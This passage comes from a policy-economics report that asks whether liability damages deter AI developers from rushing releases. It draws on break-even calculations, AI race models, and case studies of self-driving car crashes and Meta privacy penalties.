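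### Costs besides damages

A company pays its own lawyers even when it wins. AI developers have not disclosed what they spend on these cases. If 50 suits cost $5 million each to defend, the total would be $250 million, or 0.03% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Plaintiffs' lawyers can earn a lot from a large class action, but a judge may award less than they request. In the Anthropic settlement, the authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million and got $101.6 million, according to Daily Journal's *Anthropic settlement wins final approval; judge reduces lawyers' fee request by $86M* (2026).

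Developers may worry more about what a lawsuit reveals. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions. VandeHei and Allen expect plaintiffs to use companies' internal files and executives' public warnings to show that the companies knew of a danger and released the product anyway. Such evidence can support punitive damages. Like Ramakrishnan, they expect the fear of lawsuits to make companies less candid. Developers will probably reply that their warnings show how seriously they took the risk.

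Developers have also volunteered to cover some of their customers' losses. In November 2023, OpenAI promised to pay the legal costs of business customers sued for copyright infringement over ChatGPT's output, and Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have made similar promises. Hyperdimensional notes that cloud companies routinely cover customers in this way for low-risk uses, often out of their own funds. These promises don't cover bystanders injured by a customer's AI system, but they help sell the product and give the developer a reason to prevent the copying it has agreed to pay for.

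### How the sums compare with company value

No total is available for the injury claims against OpenAI, but they would have to be very large to rival the company's value. An award of $100 million on each of the 37 Tumbler Ridge claims would come to $3.7 billion, or 0.4% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The same awards would have ruined Character.AI, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. This may be one reason Character.AI gave up part of its market while OpenAI added controls and kept its teenage users.

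| Claim | Position in early December 2026 | Amount paid or sought | Share of company value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic | Final approval in July 2026 | $1.5 billion, in instalments | 0.8% of $183 billion |
| Authors v. Anthropic, had they won the maximum | Avoided by settling | $72 billion | 40% of $183 billion |
| Garcia v. Character.AI | Settled in January 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
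| Raine v. OpenAI | Awaiting trial with similar cases | No settlement announced; sum sought undisclosed | Unknown |
| Tumbler Ridge claims v. OpenAI | OpenAI seeking dismissal | No settlement announced; total sought undisclosed | Unknown |

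## How large must expected liability be to outweigh the gain from speed?

A company that considers only its own finances will delay a release if the delay saves it more in expected liability than it loses in value. The delay lowers the chance of harm by some amount Δp. Multiplying this by q, the chance of being made to pay, and H, the size of the harm, gives the saving. The company therefore waits if

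Δp × q × H > G

where G is the gain from speed. Put another way, the harm must be larger than G/(Δp × q).

### A company worth $900 billion

Suppose a company is worth $900 billion, close to investors' valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Every input in this example is an assumption. A three-month delay costs the company 1% of its value, or $9 billion, and cuts the chance of a serious harm from 3% to 1%. If the harm happens, the company has a 50% chance of having to pay for it. The delay is then financially worthwhile only if the harm exceeds $9 billion / (0.02 × 0.5) = $900 billion.

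| Decision (each cuts the chance of harm by 2 percentage points; q is one half) | Cost to the company | Harm above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay costing 1% of value | $9 billion | $900 billion |
| Three-month delay costing 0.1% of value | $900 million | $90 billion |
| A safeguard that doesn't delay the release | $50 million | $5 billion |

In the first row, the harm has to exceed the company's entire value. Without insurance, the company could not pay more than it is worth, so damages alone would never persuade it to wait.

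The result depends heavily on G. If a three-month delay pushed back all future profit by the same amount of time, the company would lose about 2.4% of its value at a 10% discount rate, and the harm would have to exceed $2.1 trillion. The 0.1% figure might suit a minor release, where few customers would leave and the next model would still come out on time. The thresholds are just as sensitive to Δp, and would all be ten times higher if waiting cut the chance of harm by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2.

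The calculation also assumes that waiting does not change q. If a court took the wait as evidence of reasonable care and q fell from 50% to 25%, the threshold for the $9 billion delay would drop to $720 billion.

A high threshold doesn't necessarily mean that liability has failed, because some delays aren't worth their cost. If waiting also cost society $9 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded $450 billion. The company's threshold is twice that, $900 billion, because it expects to pay only half the time. If half of the $9 billion were business that went to a rival, and customers lost nothing by waiting, society's threshold would fall to $225 billion. The company would then release too early for any harm between $225 billion and $900 billion.

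### Safeguards and delays

Now suppose the possible harm is $20 billion. Cutting its chance by 2 percentage points saves the company $200 million in expected liability. That is four times the price of the safeguard but only one forty-fifth of the $9 billion that a delay would cost, so the company buys the safeguard and releases on schedule.

Comparing a company's total settlements with its total valuation is misleading because liability affects each decision separately. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was only 0.8% of its value, but the decision behind it was whether to buy books or pirate them. At an assumed $30 a copy, the 482,460 works in the settlement would have cost about $14 million, and even 7 million books would have cost $210 million. Buying all 7 million would have been cheaper if Anthropic had seen more than a 14% chance of paying $1.5 billion.

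The comparison can also make liability look stronger than it is. A company might pay $10 billion for injuries that would have happened no matter when it released its product. Those damages might persuade it to change or withdraw the product, but they would give it no reason to wait three months. If the average award is $10 million and half the victims win, a delay that costs $9 billion would have to prevent 1,800 ordinary injuries to break even.

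Customers will pay for some safeguards even if nobody sues. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing businesses, which bear the cost when their chatbots are abusive or give unqualified advice. A safer model is worth more to these businesses, so the developer can charge more for it. The developer may still spend too little on safety because it collects only part of the benefit. Making the developer liable for these failures leads to similar results.

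Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where this pressure is weaker. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that AI companies work hard to prevent frequent errors that put customers off, but gain little advantage over rivals by preventing a rare catastrophe. Trout works for an AI insurer, which would benefit if developers had to insure against such risks.

### Late payment and other losses

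The thresholds so far apply if the company pays damages at once. If it pays five years later and discounts future costs at 15% a year, each dollar of damages counts as about 50 cents today (1/1.15⁵). All the thresholds in the table then double, so the $9 billion delay is worth its cost to the company only if the harm exceeds $1.8 trillion, and the safeguard only if the harm exceeds $10 billion.

The 15% discount rate is also an assumption, though some companies use high rates. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites a 1995 survey in which the chief executives of large American companies reported an average rate of 12.2%, which would leave each dollar worth 56 cents. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, found that companies' discount rates average 3 percentage points above their cost of capital, the return their investors and lenders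 expect. Both sources concern investment projects, and a company may treat possible damages differently.

Other losses work in the opposite direction. After a serious accident, customers may leave and regulators may withdraw permission to operate. Investors may sue if the company had hidden the danger from them. The company can suffer these losses even if the victims never win a case, so they are not multiplied by q. If R is their total and d is the present value of a dollar of damages, the company waits if

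Δp × (d × q × H + R) > G

Suppose an accident would cost the company 20% of its value, or $180 billion, in these other ways. A 2-point cut in the chance of an accident then saves $3.6 billion on average, before counting any damages. If the company pays damages immediately, the harm needed to justify the $9 billion delay falls from $900 billion to $540 billion. If an accident would wipe out half the company's value, the delay breaks even without any damages. The $50 million safeguard does so once these other losses reach $2.5 billion, less than 0.3% of the company's value.

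Managers also have their own money and careers at stake. An executive with $100 million in shares gains $1 million if an early release raises the share price by 1%. If an accident would cost her $50 million through a fall in the shares, a lost job or a personal lawsuit, lowering its probability by 2 percentage points is also worth $1 million to her. Personal suits are a real possibility, as the Raines named Sam Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI. However, companies and their insurers often pay executives' legal costs and settlements.

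Fear of losing the business can make a company's owners more careful or less careful. Trout describes economic research by Evans and Gilpatric on companies that could fail because of an accident or because they earn too little. If an accident is the greater threat, owners may take even more care than society needs, since bankruptcy would also cost them their future profits. If low earnings are the greater threat, they cut back on care to stay in business. Trout puts AI start-ups in the second group because they lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. That description fits Anthropic less well since it began reporting an operating profit.

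### When a rival may release first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. How much a developer loses by waiting therefore depends on whether its rivals wait too.

Suppose two companies like the one above each face a possible harm of $300 billion, so a three-month delay saves each of them $3 billion in expected liability. If they both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each only $900 million, so both benefit. But if either can gain $9 billion by releasing while the other waits, it will release, because the gain exceeds the $3 billion it would save by waiting. A company that waits alone loses $9 billion. Each therefore releases early, whatever it expects the other to do. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the AI race as this kind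 of prisoner's dilemma. A joint delay benefits both companies if the possible harm exceeds $90 billion, but the harm must exceed $900 billion to deter each from releasing while the other waits.

Formal models of AI racing go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has some ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so a team can move ahead by choosing a lower safety level.

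Suppose ability varies between 0 and 1, nobody knows anyone's ability, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Two teams then choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and they know each other's ability, the chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50%, because a close contest tempts the leader to take more risk. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, but nobody pays damages.

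People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous choices.

### Tan's double liability rule

In Tan's race between two competitors, a successful system is worth V, and the competitor that comes second gets a share S of it. Deploying costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each competitor D. Their expected payoffs are:

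First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, cancels out, so coming first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I.

Suppose the second competitor gets nothing, deploying costs $10 billion, the system is 90% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each competitor $500 billion. Each would rather come first than second if the prize exceeds $11 billion. But after accounting for its own expected loss from a catastrophe, a competitor profits from deploying only if the prize exceeds $67 billion. Accounting for both competitors' losses raises that threshold to $122 billion. With a prize of $50 billion, both would rush to deploy at an expected loss.

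If only the competitor that deploys had to pay damages, damages of $250 billion would raise the threshold from $11 billion to $39 billion. Damages of $1 trillion would raise it to $122 billion, the right level for the two competitors together. That $1 trillion equals 2D, the amount Tan's "double liability rule" requires.

Tan wants developers to set aside the damages before deployment, and forfeit them if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Tan admits two practical limits. First, no company or government could set aside 2D if D is the cost of global ruin, so the rule is more useful for severe disasters that people would survive. Smaller sums would still discourage some early deployments. Second, damages don't change what the winner gains, so a competitor that expects the winner to dominate everyone else may decide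 that losing the money is worth it. Tan therefore suggests also sharing the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the second competitor about 45% of it would raise the threshold to $122 billion without any damages.

A competitor that trusts its own system more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 88%, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by $10 billion. That covers the cost of deploying, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

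Some of these assumptions fit commercial AI poorly. Tan is partly thinking of the United States and China, and no court could make either government pay such damages. Tan also assumes that the second competitor gets almost nothing, yet in July 2026 Anthropic overtook Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon after its release. Most importantly, Tan assumes that the catastrophe is just as likely if a competitor waits, because its rival deploys instead.

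### Can rivals hold each other back?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that last assumption and reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two companies can watch each other's progress, and can pause and restart. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of what safety research can handle, so that company can reduce the danger by pausing. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, only holding back is stable, even if each company cares only about its own profit. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

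Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would hold back in more cases if they also bore some of society's losses, which is what liability is meant to achieve. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares rivalry with developers' failure to count the risks they impose on others. He models three developers and calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative risk (the sum of the monthly risks) before a developer will accept the delay.

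| Situation | Reduction in cumulative risk needed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 8.3 percentage points | 75% |
| Developers race, but each counts all the risk it adds for the three | 2.75 percentage points | 33% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 0.25 percentage points | 6% |

Damages could create the second situation by making each developer pay for the losses it risks causing the other two. Damages that also covered losses to the public, which Gan leaves out, could slow the race further. Without that added coverage, competition for the prize would keep the risk far above what a common rule achieves.

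In the same model, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a developer's expected value. At that rate, a three-month delay would cost the $900 billion company about $74 billion, and the harm would have to exceed $7.4 trillion to justify the delay. These numbers are illustrative because Gan chose the strength of competition to match an assumed pace of racing.

Friedman suggests making frontier developers share any damages that one of them cannot pay, to give them a reason to monitor each other. In Tan's model, however, liability discourages early deployment only to the extent that the first competitor to deploy pays more than the second. If the first paid $600 billion and the second $400 billion, the effect on timing would be the same as if the first alone paid $200 billion. Sharing damages would therefore have to produce enough monitoring to make up for the weaker incentive to wait.

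Liability may also miss some of the harm that racing causes. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps weaker rivals catch up and pushes the leaders to take less care. Weil thinks courts could not reasonably make that developer pay for harm the leaders then cause. He also warns that strict rules in one country may drive AI development to another, and that damages are hard to collect from a foreign developer with few assets where the victims live. A company that waits avoids liability for its own release, but the public may be no safer if such a foreign developer releases a similar system in the meantime.

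## What happened when self-driving cars caused injuries?

Makers of self-driving cars have faced much the same choice as AI developers. Each wanted to get its software on the road before its rivals did, and some of that software has hurt people. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo each had to deal with victims, regulators and investors at once, so their records give some idea of which of these groups can change a company's plans.

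### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee behind the wheel was watching television on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

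Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* that Uber's self-driving team was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, although its cars needed human help about once every 13 miles.

Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A month before the crash, Uber had given shares worth about $245 million to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to settle a claim that Uber had stolen trade secrets. Herzberg's family probably received far less than that.

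The trade-secrets settlement valued Uber at about $72 billion. Toyota invested at the same valuation in August 2018, five months after the crash. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion.

Uber had already stopped testing everywhere when Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, eight days after Herzberg's death. Uber also let its California permit expire. When Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car and left the Volvo's braking system on.

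Two years later Uber gave the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, in return for a stake in Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Press reports valued the unit at about $4 billion, little more than half its 2019 value. The unit and some other experimental projects had lost $303 million in the first nine months of 2020, when fewer people were taking ordinary Uber rides because of the pandemic and the company was trying to show investors a profit. The crash had kept the unit off the road for nine months and perhaps hurt its standing, but Uber's finances better explain the sale. Public trust did suffer. In surveys by the motoring club AAA, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% shortly after the crash, but investors still put in the $1 billion.

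### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles an hour, as The Robot Report describes. Two months earlier, California had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

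Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports the following May. Federal and state authorities later collected about $2.1 million in fines. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, or $7.4 million a day, so the settlement equaled about a day or two of losses.

Investors had valued Cruise at about $30 billion in 2021. In the quarter after the crash, the company cut the price it put on its employees' shares from $24.27 to $11.80.

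The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Officials said the company had withheld footage of the dragging, but Cruise denied withholding it. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. It never got its driverless permits back. A California State Assembly document lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit to deploy and its permit to test without a human operator.

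Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension, although California had no power over its cars in Texas or Arizona. It recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The chief executive resigned and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it began driving again in several cities with employees behind the wheel. That December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the engineers to driver assistance for its own cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

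The suspension hurt Cruise much more than the settlement did, but GM kept funding Cruise for another fourteen months and stopped mainly for financial reasons. The state might have been more lenient if Cruise had fully described the crash on the first day. If so, Cruise lost its permit partly because officials no longer believed what it told them, and the case is partly a lesson about disclosure rather than unsafe software.

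### Tesla and the Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

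In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. A few months earlier, the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the $243 million total.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury blamed the driver more than the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports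 that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million, reducing the total to roughly $170 million.

Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier sets damages at the harm divided by the probability that the company has to pay for it. Tesla would pay 1.9 times the harm as the jury measured it, which would be the right amount if companies like Tesla paid in about 53% of comparable crashes (1/0.53 is 1.9). Nobody knows the true rate, but the award looks less extravagant by this standard than when compared with Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation.

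The verdict had no visible effect on Tesla's market value, which was just under $1 trillion the day before. The shares fell 1.8% on the day of the verdict, but the S&P 500 also fell 1.6% after a poor jobs report. The shares ended roughly flat on the day Bloom upheld the award, according to Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026), an automated summary that also notes other market news that day. Tesla was worth about $43 billion at the time of the crash, so the $243 million award would have been 0.6% of its value then, compared with 0.02% at the time of the verdict. When a company grows this fast, court delays shrink damages relative to its value much more than ordinary discounting would.

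Regulators got more visible results. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after a federal investigation of Autopilot crashes, and updated the software to warn inattentive drivers more often. In December 2025 the California DMV threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state because the name Autopilot misled buyers. Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there, and the DMV dropped the threat two months later.

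Tesla settled two California suits over other Autopilot crashes in the weeks after the verdict. The verdict may have increased the amount Tesla paid to settle them.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo runs its own driverless fleet, so there is usually nobody in the car to share the blame. Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025 when a Waymo stopped in it and a passenger opened a door into her path, road.cc reports. She hit the door and then a second Waymo that was also blocking the lane. Hanki alleges that the system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists failed, and that Waymo knew its cars were causing such accidents. Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Damages* (2025) names both Waymo and Alphabet as defendants. In January 2026, another Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a Santa Monica school zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving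 System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said the child's injuries were minor.

Waymo does not publish what it pays to settle injury claims. Many of its passengers cannot take a claim to a jury, because account holders agree to private arbitration. Pedestrians and cyclists without an account have not agreed to arbitrate, as Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* points out to claimants' lawyers.

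Waymo's value has risen throughout. Investors valued it at $45 billion in October 2024 (Ashraf, 2025, *Alphabet’s Waymo Eyes $100B Valuation In Fresh Funding Round*) and at $126 billion in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion (Bloomberg, 2026, *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand*). In October 2026 it also borrowed $5 billion at a reported 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). That margin alone costs about $263 million a year, more than the Benavides verdict. Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

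Waymo's most serious dispute with regulators was over incidents in which nobody was hurt. Its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times around San Francisco on a single day in May. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one passenger thought they would die and that Waymo offered three free rides. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled nearly 3,900 of them, its second recall in just over a month. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

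On November 5, three more Waymos drove into a construction zone south of San Francisco. Six days later, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a Waymo had also appeared to go around a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too, though it still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

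A tort suit could have achieved very little here because a plaintiff needs a loss to sue over, whereas the DMV could act on the danger itself. But the ban did not affect most of Waymo's business. The company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), and its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Less than a month after the ban, Waymo was in early talks on a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026).

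### What Waymo's insurance claims show

Waymo's legal costs may be low because its cars rarely injure people. Researchers at Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, have tested this by counting liability claims, which other people make against a driver's insurance. Claims reflect fault better than crashes do, because a car hit from behind has a crash on its record but usually no successful claim against it.

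The first study by Di Lillo and colleagues, *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (2023), covered 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Human drivers in the same areas would have produced 1.11 injury claims and 3.26 property claims per million miles. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property claims per million miles, which is 76% fewer property claims. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had only about four injury claims over that distance, so even if its cars had been no safer than human drivers, there was about a 1.5% chance of seeing none.

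*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) used much more data. It compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with a record of human driving that covered more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles and was adjusted for where Waymo operates.

| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars only |
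|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The last column compares Waymo with people driving recent models, which often have automatic braking and similar aids. Chance cannot plausibly explain the result this time, because if 26 injury claims were the right number to expect, the probability of two or fewer would be about two in a billion.

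Bias is a more serious worry, since employees of the two companies wrote both studies and Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. Some claims also arrive years after a crash. The human record comes from private cars, which spend less time than taxis stopping at the kerb, where accidents like Hanki's happen. But it also includes freeway driving, which produces fewer crashes per mile than the city streets where Waymo drove most of its miles, and this makes Waymo's record look worse by comparison.

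Waymo's later figures count crashes instead of claims. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioning that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current fleet. The November ban illustrates this, because Waymo had carried the public on freeways for only about a year.

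The claims record also allows a rough estimate of Waymo's liability. At the 2024 study's rate, 270 million miles would produce about 21 injury claims. If each cost $10 million, the middle of the range reported for Cruise, the total would be $213 million, or 0.17% of Waymo's February valuation. Most injury claims cost far less than $10 million.

### Did losing permission matter more than paying damages?

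The four cases suggest at first that regulators matter and damages don't.

| Company | Known payment to victims | Share of company value | Permission lost | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Undisclosed | Unknown | Testing in Arizona | Back on the road in nine months; unit sold in 2020 |
| Cruise | $8–12 million | At most 0.04% of $30 billion | Driverless operation in California | GM ended the business after fourteen months |
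| Tesla | $243 million, under appeal | 0.02% of about $1 trillion | None | Autopilot name dropped in California marketing |
| Waymo | Undisclosed | Unknown | Freeways in California | Still expanding on other roads |

In the break-even condition for delaying a release, a lost permit is one of the losses a company suffers whether or not its victims win a case. The loss also takes effect immediately. The DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars 22 days after the crash, while Benavides's family had received no money from the verdict against Tesla more than seven years after she died.

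But whether a company gave up depended mostly on how long its parent or investors would keep paying, rather than on whether it had lost permission to operate. Argo AI, which was backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 without a fatal crash or a lost permit. Ford had concluded that a profitable robotaxi business was too far off, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Uber raised $1 billion for its self-driving unit after Arizona had suspended it. GM left more than a year after the DMV's order, when Cruise was already driving in several cities again. Waymo lost access to freeways, and its reported valuation rose. Suspensions took cars off the road and made it harder to keep funding a company, because it had to keep paying its engineers while it earned nothing. GM could probably have afforded to wait longer, since Alphabet did.

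The comparison is also biased against finding that liability deters risk, because it includes the four companies only because something had already gone wrong, while the threat of damages is supposed to prevent harm. Uber's lawyers may have talked its engineers out of many riskier tests, but crash records would not show this. A better test would compare companies that face different liability rules but the same permit rules, though nobody seems to have found a suitable set.

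Permits and lawsuits can also reinforce each other. Fear of lawsuits discourages candour, and the DMV lost trust in Cruise because the company was not candid. Regulators can offset that fear if they reliably punish concealing an accident more severely than the accident.

### How far the comparison with cars carries

Car crashes suit tort law unusually well. The victim knows that a car hit her and whose it was, and the car's cameras may have recorded the crash. The Cruise video left little doubt about what the car had done. OpenAI has complete records of Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT, but those records can't show what he would have done without it. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased screening model may never learn that a model was involved.

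Money is also usually available to pay the victim. Almost every American state requires drivers to carry insurance, though often for small amounts, and California requires companies to have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee before they can test driverless cars. AI developers have no general duty to carry insurance or provide a similar guarantee.

Crashes are also common enough to provide a baseline for comparison. Swiss Re could estimate how many claims human drivers would have generated over 25.3 million miles because insurers had already recorded so many. No such baseline exists for AI conversations with suicidal teenagers, and harms that have never happened have no claims history.

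Regulators also have an easier job with cars than with AI models. The DMV can ban a fleet from one kind of road and let it keep driving on others, and Waymo can update or stop every car it owns. The US government showed in 2026 that it could make Anthropic suspend two models, but no government can recall a model that people have downloaded onto their own computers.

The number of self-driving cars limits the losses they can cause, but that limit is high because one faulty update can affect a whole fleet. Seven Waymos made the same mistake around San Francisco in a single day. If all 4,000 of Waymo's cars each caused a $10 million injury at once, the damages would be $40 billion, about a third of the company's February valuation. With 20,000 cars, they would be $200 billion, more than the company is worth. A failure on that scale is very unlikely, because people would notice the first crashes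 and stop the fleet. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, there might be no such warning, and the harm would not depend on how many copies of the system were running.

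## Has liability changed what companies do in other industries?

Driverless cars have carried paying passengers for less than a decade. Companies in other industries have faced lawsuits for much longer, and economists have measured how some of them responded. The evidence on large technology companies comes mostly from individual cases, and some of the most expensive involve Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

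### Meta's privacy penalties

In July 2019, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay the US government $5 billion. The FTC (2019), the federal consumer protection agency, said the company had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about how much control they had over their personal information. According to ProgramBusiness' *Facebook Agrees to Pay $5 Billion in FTC Settlement*, the penalty was almost 20 times the largest earlier one for a privacy or data security violation.

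Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on July 12, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the deal. The rise added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty. But Facebook had warned investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so they had already allowed for the loss and were perhaps relieved it was no larger. Because share prices move when news differs from what investors expected, the July rise doesn't measure the penalty's total cost to Facebook.

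In March 2018, the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's shares fell almost 7% in a day, cutting its market value by about $36 billion. Investors may have worried more about losing users and facing new privacy laws than about a fine.

The settlement required Facebook to review new products for privacy risks and set up a board committee on privacy. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against it, objected that it made "no meaningful changes to the company's structure or financial incentives". Facebook could keep collecting data to sell targeted advertising, and its revenue grew from $56 billion in 2018 to $201 billion in 2025.

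State privacy laws had a clearer effect on one product. Facebook used to scan users' photographs and suggest the names of people in them. Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent collection of someone's facial data without consent and $5,000 for each reckless one. With about 6.9 million people in the class action, Facebook faced possible damages of $7 billion to $35 billion. It settled for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2021. That November the company turned the feature off and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. In 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same practice.

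Facebook was also under pressure from privacy campaigners, so the lawsuit may not have caused the 2021 decision. But when Meta began testing facial recognition again in October 2024, to catch scams that use celebrities' faces, it left out Illinois and Texas. The company and the technology were the same in every state, so state law is the most likely reason for leaving those two out.

### The 2026 trials over young users

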